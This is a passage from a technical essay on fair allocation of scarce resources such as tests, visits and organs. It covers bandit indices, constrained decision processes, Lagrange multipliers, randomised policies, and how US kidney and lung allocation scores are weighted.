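| Diabetes programme, two of three reward settings | 300 | 75 | 1.5 and 2.5 times lower (max-min) | Almost none |

When the artificial population had 33 interventions per round, max-min gave many of them to two groups that barely responded, and the total fell further. The product objective avoided this by giving more to the groups that could benefit.

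These results depend on simulations in which the planner already knows how people respond. The theoretical guarantee is much weaker because the method estimates a group's value with an upper bound, which may exceed the true value by up to (*N* − *b*)*H*, where *N* is the group's size, *b* its budget per round and *H* the number of rounds. For 25 people, 5 interventions per round and 20 rounds, the error could be as large as 400, compared with a maximum reward of 500 for the group.

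Using one Whittle ranking for everyone would be riskier, because that index assumes the total reward is a sum over arms. *Global Rewards in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Raman, Shi and Fang, 2024) studies rewards that do not split this way, such as the chance that at least one volunteer accepts a food delivery. In the worst case, a ranking computed in advance achieves only about 1/*K* of the optimum when the planner chooses *K* arms per round. In one example, a planner chooses two of four options, which cover topics {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2} and {3, 4}. The two largest options rank highest but together cover only three topics, although another pair would cover all four.

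Raman and colleagues repair this by recomputing the indices after each choice within a round. Once the planner has picked {1, 2, 3}, its duplicate adds nothing and {3, 4} adds a topic. In their experiments on synthetic and food-rescue data, policies that adapted within a round beat fixed rankings. Their theory requires diminishing returns, which rules out using the smaller of two group totals as the objective. When both totals are zero, adding a case in group 1 leaves the smaller total unchanged, but adding the same case after group 2 has one raises it by 1. The sum of log(1 + total) over the groups has diminishing returns, so it fits their theory better.

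### Learning under a welfare function

Pardeshi and colleagues consider a programme that must learn who benefits while it allocates. In each round it gives *k* resources to *n* people, at most one each, and observes the benefit only for those who receive one. If person *i* gains *μ_i* on average from a resource and receives one with probability *p_i*, their expected benefit is *μ_i p_i*. The goal is to choose the probabilities that maximise a welfare function of these expected benefits.

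Suppose there is one resource per round and two people, who would gain 0.9 and 0.3 from it. Maximising the total gives every resource to the first person. Max-min gives them chances of 0.25 and 0.75, so each expects 0.225. The product objective gives each a chance of one half, whatever their gains, because the gains only multiply the product by a constant. In this model, Nash welfare with equal weights is therefore equivalent to equal allocation rates.

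The proposed algorithm, SWF-UCB, computes an optimistic estimate of each person's gain, finds the best probabilities for those estimates and draws the recipients accordingly. People with little data get higher estimates, which leads the programme to learn about them. Regret is the total welfare lost compared with the best fixed lottery chosen with knowledge of the true gains. After *T* rounds it is at most of order *n* + √(*nkT*), ignoring logarithms, and no algorithm can improve on order √(*nkT*) in general.

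In simulations with 50 people and up to 256,000 rounds, regret grew roughly as √*T*, as the theory predicts. For max-min and Gini objectives, regret was highest with about 20 resources per round. With fewer resources, each mistake adds less regret, and with nearly enough for everyone, few allocation choices remain. For Nash welfare, regret was close to zero because the best lottery doesn't depend on the unknown gains.

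The guarantee becomes useful only in long programmes. With 50 people and 20 resources, √(*nkT*)/*T* is 1 after 1,000 rounds, which equals the highest possible benefit in the simulations. It falls to about 0.06 after 256,000 rounds. The model also assumes that each person's average gain never changes, however often they have received a resource. This may be reasonable for tutoring slots or ranger patrols, two uses that Pardeshi and colleagues suggest, but it doesn't fit a clinic where a positive test removes the patient from the list.

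## Parity and error-rate constraints: why one ranking is not enough

Suppose a health department, instead of choosing a weight, requires the two-person clinic to give both groups the same expected number of tests, discounted at 0.9 per day as before. Testing A first gives group 1 one discounted test and group 2 only 0.9. Testing B first reverses the numbers. Neither order meets the requirement, and no group weight can fix this, because a weight can only pick one of the two orders.

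Tossing a fair coin to decide which group is tested first satisfies the constraint. Each group then receives an expected 0.95 discounted tests, and the clinic finds an expected 0.475 discounted cases, halfway between the 0.48 and 0.47 of the fixed orders.

Adding a multiplier for the constraint leads to the same policy. The constraint requires group 2's tests minus group 1's to be at least zero, so a multiplier *y* adds *y* to the reward for a test in group 2 and subtracts *y* from the reward for a test in group 1. At *y* = 0.05, A's test is worth 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25 and B's is worth 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. The clinic should start with A when *y* is below 0.05 and with B when it is above. At exactly 0.05 the two orders tie, so the clinic can choose between them at random, with probabilities set by the constraint.

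The multiplier also measures how quickly the number of cases found rises as the requirement is loosened slightly. If the department allowed a gap of 0.05 in group 1's favour, the clinic could start with A three times in four and find 0.4775 cases. The gain of 0.0025 over allowing no gap is the multiplier times the allowed gap.

Each group in this clinic has one member, so requiring equal tests is the same as requiring equal shares of cases found. In terms of cases, the multiplier of 0.05 makes a case in group 2 count 1 + 0.05/0.20 = 1.25 and a case in group 1 count 1 − 0.05/0.30 = 0.83. Their ratio is 1.5, the group weight at which the two orders tied before. A constraint on the share of cases found therefore leads to a group weight, plus odds for breaking the tie. A constraint on tests leads to a flat bonus per test, which differs from the weight in a larger clinic. Testing a member of group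 2 with a 0.02 chance of infection would be worth 0.07 with the bonus but only 0.025 with the weight.

### Fair policies that have to randomise

The goal in a constrained Markov decision process is to maximise the expected total of one reward while keeping the expected totals of others within limits. Wen and colleagues prove that demographic parity can make randomising necessary, and that sometimes no policy satisfies parity.

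Their example has a discount factor of 0.5. A member of the majority receives a benefit of 1 in every period after the first, whatever the decision-maker does. For a member of the minority, one choice in the first period leads to a benefit of 2 in every later period, and the other leads to nothing. The majority's discounted average is 0.5 and the minority's is 1 or 0, so the decision-maker can equalise them only by tossing a coin. If both choices led to nothing, the minority would receive 0 under every policy and parity would be impossible.

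A fair policy always exists when the benefit depends only on the action a person receives, such as a loan or a test, because the decision-maker can give everyone the same probability of receiving it. That policy may perform poorly, as random testing did in the clinic with 550 kits.

To find the best fair policy, Wen and colleagues use a linear programme. Its unknowns λ(*s*, *a*) are the discounted shares of time that the process spends in state *s* while the decision-maker takes action *a*. It maximises the sum of λ(*s*, *a*) times the reward, subject to

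$$\sum_a \lambda(s',a)=(1-\beta)D(s')+\beta\sum_{s,a}\lambda(s,a)P(s'\mid s,a)\quad\text{for every state } s'$$

$$\frac{1}{p_g}\sum_{s\in g,\,a}\lambda(s,a)\,\rho(s,a)=c\quad\text{for every group } g$$

*D* gives the probabilities of the starting states, *P* gives the probabilities of moving between states, *p_g* is group *g*'s share of the population and ρ is the benefit to the person. The first condition makes the time spent in a state match the rate at which the process arrives there. The second requires parity at a common level *c*, which solving the linear programme determines. The policy then takes action *a* in state *s* with probability λ(*s*, *a*) divided by the sum of λ over all actions in that state, and it randomises wherever this probability is strictly between 0 and 1. The method works only if the number of states is finite and people never change group.

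Wen and colleagues also simulated a bank that decides repeatedly whether to lend to an applicant. They based the applicants on US credit-score data and assumed that a refusal makes an applicant less likely to repay later loans. This model has infinitely many states, so they used a search method instead of the linear programme. They allowed a gap of 0.10 between majority and minority applicants:

| Policy | Bank's reward / gap, equal lending rates | Bank's reward / gap, equal rates for qualified applicants |
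|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 10.43 / 0.42 | 10.43 / 0.37 |
| Constraint that ignores the effects of lending on applicants | 10.41 / 0.14 | 10.43 / 0.11 |
| Constraint that includes those effects | 10.40 / 0.10 | 10.43 / 0.10 |
| Same lending probability for everyone | 10.00 / 0 | 10.00 / 0 |

Meeting the limit on lending rates reduced the bank's reward by 0.3 per cent, while lending at random reduced it by about 4 per cent. The researchers chose the harm from a refusal by hand, so the figures illustrate the method more than they measure a real loss. A bank can also lend to everyone who qualifies, whereas a clinic with few kits can test more people in one group only by testing fewer in another.

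### How many rankings a policy needs

The linear programme has a row for every state of the whole system, so it becomes unmanageable when there are many arms. Denardo and colleagues avoid this when the arms satisfy the conditions of the index theorem. They show that a bandit with *W* constraints on expected rewards has an optimal policy that randomly picks one of at most *W* + 1 rankings at the start and follows it to the end. Each ranking lists every state of every arm, and the decision-maker uses the arm whose current state ranks highest. Each of these rankings is optimal for an unconstrained bandit whose reward is the original reward plus the constrained rewards, each weighted by its multiplier.

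The number *W* + 1 comes from a much smaller linear programme. Let α_π be the probability of drawing ranking π, *V*₀(π) its expected original reward, and *V_w*(π) its expected total of the reward in constraint *w*, which must reach *C_w*. The problem is then

$$\max_{\alpha\ge 0}\ \sum_\pi \alpha_\pi V_0(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_\pi\alpha_\pi=1,\qquad \sum_\pi\alpha_\pi V_w(\pi)\ge C_w\ \ (w=1,\dots,W)$$

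This linear programme has *W* + 1 rows, and any solvable one has an optimal solution with no more non-zero variables than rows. An equality constraint also takes one row, but its multiplier may be negative. Requiring equal testing rates in five groups imposes four equality constraints, so the programme has five rows and some optimal solution uses at most five rankings.

It remains to show that if any policy meets the limits, some mix of rankings does too. Suppose no mix does. By linear programming duality, there are non-negative weights *y_w* on the constraints for which every ranking earns a weighted reward below Σ*y_wC_w*. Maximizing this weighted reward is an ordinary bandit problem, so some ranking is optimal among all policies, and every policy therefore earns less than Σ*y_wC_w*. But a policy that met every limit would earn at least that much, so no such policy exists. The same argument,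 with a minimum original reward added as a further limit, shows that no policy meeting the limits earns more original reward than the best mix that meets them.

Twenty arms with three states each have more than 10⁸¹ rankings, too many to list. Denardo and colleagues use column generation, which adds rankings only as it needs them. In the two-person clinic, the method could start with "B first", which meets the limit with room to spare. The multiplier is then zero, and the best ranking is "A first", worth 0.48 compared with 0.47 for "B first". The method adds "A first" and solves the small linear programme again, which gives each ranking a probability of one half and sets the multiplier to 0.05. With this multiplier, the best ranking is worth 0.475, the same as the mix, so the method stops.

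Each round mainly requires solving and evaluating one ordinary bandit. The work is proportional to (*W* + 2) times the sum of the cubes of the arms' state counts, where *W* is the number of constraints. For 20 three-state arms and one constraint, that is 3 × 20 × 27 = 1,620 units. Denardo and colleagues say that a few rounds may be enough but offer no guarantee.

With a single constraint, the two rankings need differ only in the order of two neighbouring entries, so a clinic could publish one list and say which two entries it will order by lot. With two constraints, this can fail. In an example with three arms, using any arm ends the process, and the constraints require using arm *b* with probability at least 0.3 and arm *c* with probability at least 0.1. The best policy uses *a*, *b* and *c* with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It therefore needs a ranking with each arm at the top, and three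 such rankings cannot be ordered so that each differs from the next by one swap of neighbours.

### Corners and edges

A plot of the two groups' expected outcomes shows which outcomes weights can reach. Each policy is a point, and randomising between two policies can reach any point on the line between them. The achievable points therefore fill a polygon whose corners are policies that do not randomise. A pair of weights sets a direction, and the best policy for those weights is the corner furthest in that direction. As group 2's weight rises, the best policy stays at one corner and then jumps to the next. At the weight where it jumps, every point on the edge between the two corners is optimal.

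The clinic with 550 kits has four corners:

| Weight on group 2 | Tests (group 1 / group 2) | Cases found (group 1 / group 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 550 / 0 | 102 / 0 |
| 0.2 to 1 | 500 / 50 | 100 / 10 |
| 1 to 5 | 425 / 125 | 85 / 25 |
| Above 5 | 0 / 550 | 0 / 42 |

The equal-yield allocation (425 and 125 tests) is a corner, so the clinic can select it with an ordinary weight. The allocation with equal shares of cases found (60 and 30 cases) and the one with equal testing rates (55 and 31) both lie on the edge between the last two corners. At a weight of 5, all points on that edge score the same, so the weight doesn't determine which one the clinic should choose.

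The clinic could reach 60 and 30 in expectation by using the 425/125 plan with probability 0.71 and giving every kit to group 2 otherwise, but group 1 would then get no tests in 29 per cent of runs. Splitting the kits 300/250 is better because it finds the same expected numbers without a lottery. This split is possible because, at a weight of 5, a high-risk person in group 1 and a low-risk person in group 2 are worth the same, so the clinic can break some of these ties in favour of each group. The result on *W* + 1 rankings guarantees that a lottery is sufficient, but the clinic may not need one when many people tie.

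### Contact networks and negative rewards

Denardo and colleagues assume that every arm is available from the start, so their theorem does not cover a contact network, where one test makes others possible. We can infer from their proof that the result probably carries over to networks without loops. The proof requires that, for each set of prices, some ranking is optimal. The recursion of Choo and colleagues gives such a ranking whenever the reward depends only on the person tested and the result, which remains true when the reward includes a price per test or per case.

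The three-person network provides a check. Let B and C belong to group 2, and require equal discounted tests per person. Starting with A gives rates of 1 for group 1 and 0.855 for group 2. Starting with B, and testing C next only if B is positive, gives 0.882 and 0.914. The clinic can comply by starting with A in 18 per cent of runs and with B in the rest. The multiplier is about 0.0056, which lowers A's index from 0.3000 to 0.2944. Each member of group 2 contributes half of that group's rate, so the index of B's branch gains half the multiplier per test and rises from 0.2915 to 0.2944. The two indices are then equal, as they should be if the clinic is to randomise between A and B.

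A multiplier can also push a reward below zero. Suppose the original clinic gains a third patient, A2, who is in group 1 and has a 0.02 chance of infection, and the department requires equal *total* tests for the two groups. At a multiplier of 0.05, testing A2 is worth 0.02 − 0.05 = −0.03. The best policy tests A and B in random order and never tests A2, even though the clinic has a free day. This is a good reason to state parity requirements per person rather than as totals.

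Denardo and colleagues allow negative rewards, but their decision-maker must always use some arm until the process ends. A designer can allow a day off by adding a dummy arm that never changes and gives zero reward. This arm ranks above A2. If the software accepts only rewards of zero or more, the designer can add the same constant to the rewards of every test and the dummy arm. Because the clinic uses exactly one arm a day, every policy gains the same amount and the order does not change.

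### Which requirements fit the method

Multipliers and lotteries work when the requirement is linear, meaning that it compares expected totals divided by fixed numbers. The goals from earlier sections differ in what they divide by:

| Requirement | Divides by | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Equal testing rates | Group size | Multipliers and a lottery over rankings |
| Equal share of cases found | Expected infections in the group | Multipliers and a lottery over rankings |
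| Equal yield per test | Number of tests, which the policy controls | Multipliers and a lottery, repeated for each possible common yield |
| Equal chances every day | Group size | A price for each day, with the date in the state |
| Equal totals in every run | Group size | A record of past tests in the state |

The linear programme can also give priority to the worse-off group by maximising a number *t* while requiring every group's expected score to be at least *t*.

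For the share of cases found, the prior fixes the denominator, because a group's expected number of infections is the sum of its members' infection probabilities. If those probabilities are unknown, the clinic has to estimate them as it tests. The denominator stays fixed only if testing does not change who is infected. Deng, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints*, study decisions such as lending, which affect who will be qualified later. The number of qualified people then depends on the policy, so equal opportunity is no longer linear. A testing programme has the same problem if treating the cases it finds prevents new infections.

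Equal yield is harder because it requires every group to have the same ratio of cases to tests, and the policy controls both. The designer can fix a target yield *q* and require each group's cases to equal *q* times its tests. This constraint is linear because each positive test adds 1 − *q* to the difference between the two sides and each negative test subtracts *q*. The designer then solves the problem for a range of targets and keeps the best result.

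That approach can wrongly accept a policy that never tests one of the groups. In the two-person clinic, A's test has a yield of 0.30 and B's has 0.20, whatever the order, so testing both can't give equal yields. Yet at *q* = 0.30 both equations hold if the clinic tests A and never tests B, because zero cases equal 0.30 times zero tests. A designer who wants equal yield should therefore also require a minimum testing rate for each group. With that requirement, the method correctly finds that no policy for the clinic complies.

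Requiring equal chances every day adds a separate constraint, with its own Lagrange multiplier, for each day. The multipliers can make rewards depend on the date. Such rewards fail the waiting-arm test, so the index theorem no longer supplies the ranking. The two-person clinic happens to avoid this problem because a fair coin gives each group a one-half chance of a test on each day.

### The case against the coin toss

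A coin toss gives parity only in expectation. An auditor will still find a gap of 0.1 discounted tests in the clinic's log, the same as under a fixed order. If group 2 loses the toss, its members may not be satisfied with having had an even chance.

One reply is that the designer can often choose a better lottery. Suppose the clinic has two patients like A and two like B. At a multiplier of 0.05, all four tests are worth 0.25, so every order is optimal for the priced reward. Any lottery that equalises the expected tests is then optimal:

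| Equal chances of | Gap in discounted tests in every run | Expected discounted cases |
|---|---|---|
| AABB and BBAA | 0.361 | 0.860 |
| ABBA and BAAB | 0.019 | 0.860 |

Both lotteries satisfy the constraint and find the same number of cases, but the second keeps the groups nearly equal in every run. Column generation does not account for this difference. If it starts from BBAA, it adds AABB and stops, because that mix is already optimal. A designer should therefore look among the tied rankings for ones that alternate between groups.

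Repetition also helps if the coin tosses are independent. If 100 clinics like the original one each toss their own coin, the average gap across clinics has a standard deviation of 0.01, a tenth of the gap in each clinic. But if the health department tosses one coin for all 100, the full gap of 0.1 remains.

Drawing lots is also arguably fair in itself when people have equal claims and someone has to go first. The argument is weaker for A and B, because A is more likely to be infected. A could reasonably ask why the department wants equal testing rates at all, and tossing a coin does not justify that goal.

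If the department insists on realised parity, the designer has to add past tests to the state, as with the catch-up weight.

### Guaranteed service when arms keep changing

Constraints have a different appeal for restless arms, where the usual ranking can exclude some people entirely. In a simulation in *Efficient Resource Allocation with Fairness Constraints in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Li and Varakantham, 2022), a programme could visit 10 of 100 people at each of 1,000 steps. Under the Whittle index, almost half of them never received a visit.

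Li and Varakantham require at least η visits to each person, or each community, in every window of *L* steps. Their rule follows the Whittle ranking until someone is about to miss a deadline, then visits that person instead of the lowest-ranked person it would otherwise have visited. They prove that waiting until the deadline is optimal under certain conditions, but the proof assumes that the Whittle ranking is optimal for everyone else, which is not true in general.

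The conditions are also narrow. Suppose each person is in either a good or a bad state. Let *d*₀ be the probability that an unvisited person in a good state will be in a good state at the next step, minus the same probability for an unvisited person in a bad state. Let *d*₁ be the same difference when both are visited. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an unlimited horizon, if a person's chance of being in a good state rises while they wait and *d*₁ is 0.5, the condition holds when *d*₀ is 0.2 but fails when it is 0.3. If a person gets worse while waiting and *d*₀ is 0.8, the condition holds when *d*₁ is 0.05 but fails when it is 0.1. The proof therefore covers few of the patients for whom a long wait matters most.

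In the experiments with two required visits per window, the rule did better than the simpler baselines when the window was 30 or 50 steps, but results were considerably worse at 15 steps. No policy could meet the 15-step requirement as stated, because two visits for each of 100 people take 200 visits, and 10 visits per step provide only 150 in 15 steps.

Herlihy, Prins and colleagues (2021), in *Planning to Fairly Allocate*, explain why a deadline cannot be built into the index. Raising one person's index enough to guarantee a visit requires knowing how everyone else ranks, so the arms are no longer separate problems. If everyone's index can be raised this way, several people may move up at once and compete for the same places.

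Their method, ProbFair, instead gives each person a fixed chance *p* of a visit at every step, with a minimum ℓ and a maximum *u*. The chances add up to the number of visits available, and a sampling procedure selects exactly that many people each time. If *a*(*p*) is a person's chance of recovering from bad condition and *b*(*p*) the chance of staying in good condition, the long-run share of time in good condition is

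$$f(p)=\frac{a(p)}{1-b(p)+a(p)}$$

For example, suppose a visit raises the chance of recovery from 0.2 to 0.5 and the chance of staying well from 0.6 to 0.9. Without visits, the person is in good condition a third of the time. With a one-in-five chance of a visit at each step, the chance of recovery (*a*) becomes 0.26 and the chance of staying well (*b*) becomes 0.66, so the person is in good condition 43 per cent of the time. ProbFair chooses the visit probabilities that maximise the sum of these shares of time across people, to within any chosen margin. This result is guaranteed only relative to other policies that use fixed probabilities and ignore people's current condition.

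Herlihy and colleagues simulated 100 people, 20 visits per step and 180 steps. In the table, a benefit of 0 means no visits and 100 means the Whittle ranking. Unevenness measures how far the distribution of visits is from equal, again with Whittle at 100:

| Policy | Minimum visits per person | Benefit | Unevenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whittle ranking | None | 100 | 100 |
| ProbFair, ℓ = 0.056 | 10 on average | 89 | 82 |
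| Whittle with 18-step windows | 10 | 91 | 74 |
| ProbFair, ℓ = 0.1 | 18 on average | 81 | 60 |
| Whittle with 10-step windows | 18 | 82 | 53 |
| Fixed rotation | 36 | 57 | 0 |

The window rules in the table reserve randomly placed visits in each window for people who have not yet had one. They have no proof of optimality, but they were slightly more beneficial and more even than ProbFair at both levels. Their minimum also holds in every run. When the researchers removed the minimum from ProbFair, it achieved 97 per cent of the Whittle benefit. Ignoring people's condition therefore reduced the benefit by about 3 points, and most of the remaining loss came from the guarantee of service.

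A designer can also require a minimum share of visits over the long run. Wang, Xiong and Li (2024), in *Online Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Long-Term Fairness Constraints*, first relax the budget so that it has to hold only on average, which turns the problem into a manageable linear programme. A person's index in each state is the fraction of the time that the solution would serve them in that state. The algorithm then serves the people with the highest indices, up to the true budget at each step. Wang, Xiong and Li prove that when the algorithm has to learn how people respond, the total shortfalls in reward and in guaranteed service grow roughly as the square root of the number of steps. The average shortfall per step therefore roughly halves when the algorithm runs four times as long. They measure the reward shortfall against an index policy that becomes optimal only in large systems,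 because the exact optimum is too hard to compute.

### Parity at every step, and quotas

Deng and colleagues require parity at each step of a process that repeats in episodes, such as an annual round of admissions. Their algorithm learns from earlier episodes and gradually tightens the permitted gap between groups. They prove that the reward loss and the parity violation both shrink at least as fast as one over the cube root of the number of episodes, apart from logarithmic factors. Halving either bound takes about eight times as many episodes.

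The guarantee assumes that a person can move from any state to any other in a single step. This is plausible for credit scores but does not hold in the clinic, where a tested person never becomes untested. The computation is also difficult because the decision-maker sees a person's features but not whether the person is qualified, and a policy that uses only the features makes the optimisation non-linear. Deng and colleagues gave a commercial solver up to five minutes per problem. In eight-step lending simulations, their method achieved smaller parity gaps at a given reward than adding an unfairness penalty to the objective.

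Quotas also weaken the 63 per cent guarantee that greedy rules have under diminishing returns. Suppose the department caps the number of choices from each group. Each choice in the best plan then has a counterpart from the same group in the greedy plan. The greedy choice added at least as much value as the best plan's choice would have added at that point, because the clinic could have picked either. Adding the best plan to the greedy plan would therefore at most double the greedy plan's value, so the greedy plan achieves at least half of the best value.

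The greedy rule can find only half as many cases as the best plan. Suppose a clinic may hold one outreach event in each group's neighbourhood. In group 1's neighbourhood, one possible event would find Ana and another would find Ben. The only possible event in group 2's neighbourhood would find Ana. If the greedy rule breaks the initial tie by choosing group 1's event for Ana, the second event adds nothing, and the clinic finds one case instead of the two it would have found by choosing the event for Ben.

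## Setting the weight from a target

A health department rarely knows what weight it wants, but it can often state what a group should receive. "The programme should find at least half of group 2's cases" is easier to debate than "a case in group 2 should count five times". In the clinic with 550 kits, the two statements lead to the same allocation, and a designer can calculate the weight from the target.

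### Reading the weight off a linear programme

In that clinic, high-risk people have a 0.20 chance of infection and everyone else has a 0.04 chance. Let *a* and *b* be the numbers of tests for high-risk and low-risk members of group 1, and *c* and *d* the same for group 2. Group 2 has 60 cases, so finding half of them means finding 30. The clinic solves

$$\max\ 0.20a+0.04b+0.20c+0.04d$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad a+b+c+d\le 550,\qquad 0.20c+0.04d\ge 30,\qquad a\le 500,\qquad c\le 125$$

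with similar limits on *b* and *d*. The solution is 300 tests for high-risk people in group 1 and 125 for each risk level in group 2, which finds 90 cases.

The solver also returns a multiplier for each constraint. The target's multiplier is 4 because, at the five-to-one exchange rate found earlier, one more case in group 2 means five fewer in group 1, which lowers the total by 4.

A case in group 2 therefore has a weight of 5, which is 1 as a case plus 4 for its contribution to the target. Several plans tied at this weight earlier, so the clinic still has to choose the one with the required split.

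These three targets all lead to the same 300/250 split but change the reward in different ways:

| Target for group 2 | Multiplier | Change to the reward |
|---|---|---|
| At least 30 cases found | 4 | A case in group 2 counts 5 |
| At least 250 tests | 0.16 | Each test in group 2 earns an extra 0.16 |
| At least a third of all cases found | 1.71 | A case counts 2.14 in group 2 and 0.43 in group 1 |

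The target in the last row can be written as (1 − *s*)*C*₂ − *sC*₁ ≥ 0, where *s* is the required share and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the numbers of cases found in each group. With a multiplier *y* on this constraint, a case in group 2 counts as 1 + (1 − *s*)*y* and a case in group 1 counts as 1 − *sy*. Only the ratio of these two values affects the ranking, and here it is 5 again.

A multiplier of zero means the best unweighted plan already meets the target. No weight can meet a target above 70 per cent for group 2, because the clinic would find only 42 of that group's 60 cases even if the group received all 550 kits.

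### Searching for the weight

Many designers have a simulator but no linear programme. They can guess a weight, simulate the best policy for it, and raise or lower the weight depending on the result. Bisection does this efficiently by halving the range of possible weights at each step. It works if group 2's outcome never falls as its weight rises.

For exactly optimal policies, the earlier argument that raising a group's weight above 1 never reduces the number of its cases found also works between any two weights. Raising group 2's weight also never increases the number of cases found in group 1, so group 2's share of the total never falls.

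Suppose each group has 1,000 members, with risks spread evenly from 0 to 0.30 in group 1 and from 0 to 0.20 in group 2. The clinic has 550 kits and wants to find 40 of group 2's 100 cases. Weights of 1 and 2 find 24.3 and 61.4, so the answer lies between them:

| Weight tried | Group 2 cases found | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 47.4 | 1 to 1.5 |
| 1.25 | 37.4 | 1.25 to 1.5 |
| 1.375 | 42.8 | 1.25 to 1.375 |
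| 1.3125 | 40.2 | 1.25 to 1.3125 |

The search gives a weight of about 1.31. The clinic then tests people in group 1 whose risk exceeds 0.203 and people in group 2 whose risk exceeds 0.155, and the ratio of those two thresholds is the weight. Compared with no weighting, the clinic finds about 16 more cases in group 2 and about 18 fewer in group 1.

The argument fails if the target is for a different quantity from the one the weight multiplies. Suppose a van can either go to a festival or make home visits. At the festival, it would give 40 tests to group 2 and find 2 cases in that group and 5 in group 1. On home visits, it would give only 10 tests to group 2 but find 4 cases in that group and 2 in group 1. Once a case in group 2 counts more than 1.5 times as much as a case in group 1, the van makes home visits, and group 2's tests fall from 40 to 10. If a designer has a target for tests but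 keeps raising the weight on cases, group 2 will move away from the target.

An approximate policy may also do worse at one weight than at a slightly lower one. Using the same simulated patients at every weight removes some of the noise. With several groups, raising one group's weight can push another below its target, so the designer has to adjust the weights together. A linear programme does this automatically.

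Leshchikova, Kuskova and colleagues (2026), in *Signed Exposure*, apply bisection to a one-off allocation in which an automated agent contacts users of a dating platform, some of whom do not want to hear from it. They want to control the burden ratio, which is unwanted contacts per woman divided by unwanted contacts per man. They search over the ratio of women's contact rate to men's instead of a reward weight. For each ratio of contact rates, the agent contacts the most receptive members of each group.

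They prove that, for a fixed number of contacts, the burden ratio rises continuously and strictly with the contact ratio. The proof requires the average receptivity of the people contacted to fall steadily as the agent reaches further into a group. Each achievable burden target then corresponds to exactly one contact ratio. Equal burden lies between the unconstrained ratio and equal contact rates if women bear less of the burden than men at the first and more at the second. In a survey of 2,499 users, where women were less receptive on average, the results were:

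| Share of users contacted | Contact ratio without a constraint | Contact ratio at equal burden | Burden ratio at equal contact rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.54 | 0.70 | 1.69 |
| 25% | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.29 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.91 | 1.13 |

The search in the first row took fifty halving steps, though seven or eight would have been enough. Resampling the survey gave a 90 per cent interval of 0.65 to 0.78 for the equal-burden ratio, which is much wider than the error that would remain after seven or eight steps. A designer who needs a weight can calculate it from the solution as in the clinic, by dividing the men's receptivity threshold by the women's.

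Reaching a target for contacts does not show that the agent has chosen the right people. In a simulation by Leshchikova and colleagues, doubling the measurement error in women's scores moved the contact ratio closer to equality, from 0.62 to 0.90. But it also raised the burden ratio from 0.73 to 1.61, because the agent was contacting more women who did not want to be contacted.

### Score weights for US kidneys

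The best-known use of multipliers in this way is in allocating kidneys from deceased donors. The United States ranks waiting patients with a point system, so a designer must turn group targets into weights on a few criteria that doctors and patients can understand. Farias, Trichakis and Bertsimas (2013) developed a method for this in *Fairness, Efficiency, and Flexibility in Organ Allocation for Kidney Transplantation*.

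Their method starts with the patients and kidneys of a past period. Let *v*(*p*, *o*) be the number of life years that patient *p* would gain from kidney *o*, and let *x*(*p*, *o*) be 1 if the patient receives it. With hindsight, the designer can solve a matching problem that maximises total life years:

$$\max\ \sum_{p,o}v(p,o)\,x(p,o)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{p,o}a_k(p,o)\,x(p,o)\ge b_k\ \text{ for each target } k$$

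Each kidney goes to at most one patient, and each patient receives at most one kidney. To require at least 3,000 transplants for group 2, for example, the designer sets *a_k* to 1 for that group's patients and *b_k* to 3,000. The solver's multipliers *y_k* then give each patient–kidney pair an adjusted value:

$$\tilde v(p,o)=v(p,o)+\sum_k y_k\,a_k(p,o)$$

If group 2's multiplier is 2, a transplant for one of its members counts as two extra life years. The designer then regresses the adjusted values on the permitted criteria, such as waiting time and medical urgency. The regression coefficients become the weights in the point system, and each new kidney goes to the compatible patient with the most points.

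Farias and colleagues computed the weights from one half of 2008 and tested them on the other, using the same simulation tools and data as US policymakers. They compared their point system with one that policymakers had recently proposed. Theirs used the same criteria and satisfied the same fairness constraints, so the groups received similar shares, but it gained 8 per cent more life years. The proposed rule therefore wasted life years even by its own standard of fairness. Relaxing some of the constraints, which gives up part of that standard, increased the gain to as much as 30 per cent.

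The method maximises life years only approximately. The linear programme's multipliers are calculated with all kidney arrivals known in advance, whereas a real allocation system must assign each kidney before later arrivals are known. Testing on a different half of the year guards against weights that suit only one set of patients, but it does not make the point system optimal.

Assigning each kidney on arrival loses more. Suppose patient P would gain 10 years from today's kidney and 9 from tomorrow's, while Q would gain 8 from today's and 2 from tomorrow's. If both kidneys were known in advance, the best assignment would give today's to Q and tomorrow's to P, for a total of 8 + 9 = 17 years. A system that gives each kidney on arrival to the waiting patient who gains most from it would give today's to P and tomorrow's to Q, for a total of 10 + 2 = 12 years.

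The regression can also shrink a group's bonus. Suppose there are 100 patients in each group, and group 2's multiplier is 2. The score cannot use group membership, but it can use whether a patient has had long dialysis, as 70 patients in group 2 and 40 in group 1 have. If dialysis is otherwise unrelated to the value of a transplant, the regression gives 0.61 points for it. The average gap between the groups is then 0.61 × 0.30 = 0.18 points, less than a tenth of the 2 points set by the linear programme.

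A designer should therefore simulate the finished score and check the share each group actually receives. If group 2 receives less than its target, the designer can raise that target in the linear programme or search directly for a larger weight on dialysis.

### Continuous distribution and the lung dispute

The US transplant network, the OPTN, has since started to redesign its rules for all organs around such scores. Its board approved a framework called continuous distribution in December 2018. The OPTN says the framework replaces the hard boundaries in the older rules with one score, which adds points for urgency, survival after transplant, biology, access and ease of placement.

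*Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* describes a design process that used machine learning, simulation and optimisation to show policymakers the efficient trade-offs between their aims, so that they could see the likely results before choosing a weight. Lungs were the first organ to get a policy designed this way, and the network has allocated them under it since 9 March 2023. Simulations projected that the policy would reduce deaths on the waiting list by about 20 per cent. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026) reports that early analyses found more transplants and fewer waiting-list deaths.

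The network has already changed the weights. In October 2025 its federal overseer, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), linked the new lung policy to a rise in hospitals receiving organs outside the ranked order. According to OPTN (2026), the board approved a change by emergency action on 20 November 2025, following an HRSA directive. The percentages below come from HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*:

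| Part of the lung score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | 25 | 23.6 |
| Survival after transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Candidate biology (blood type, antibodies, height) | 15 | 14.2 |
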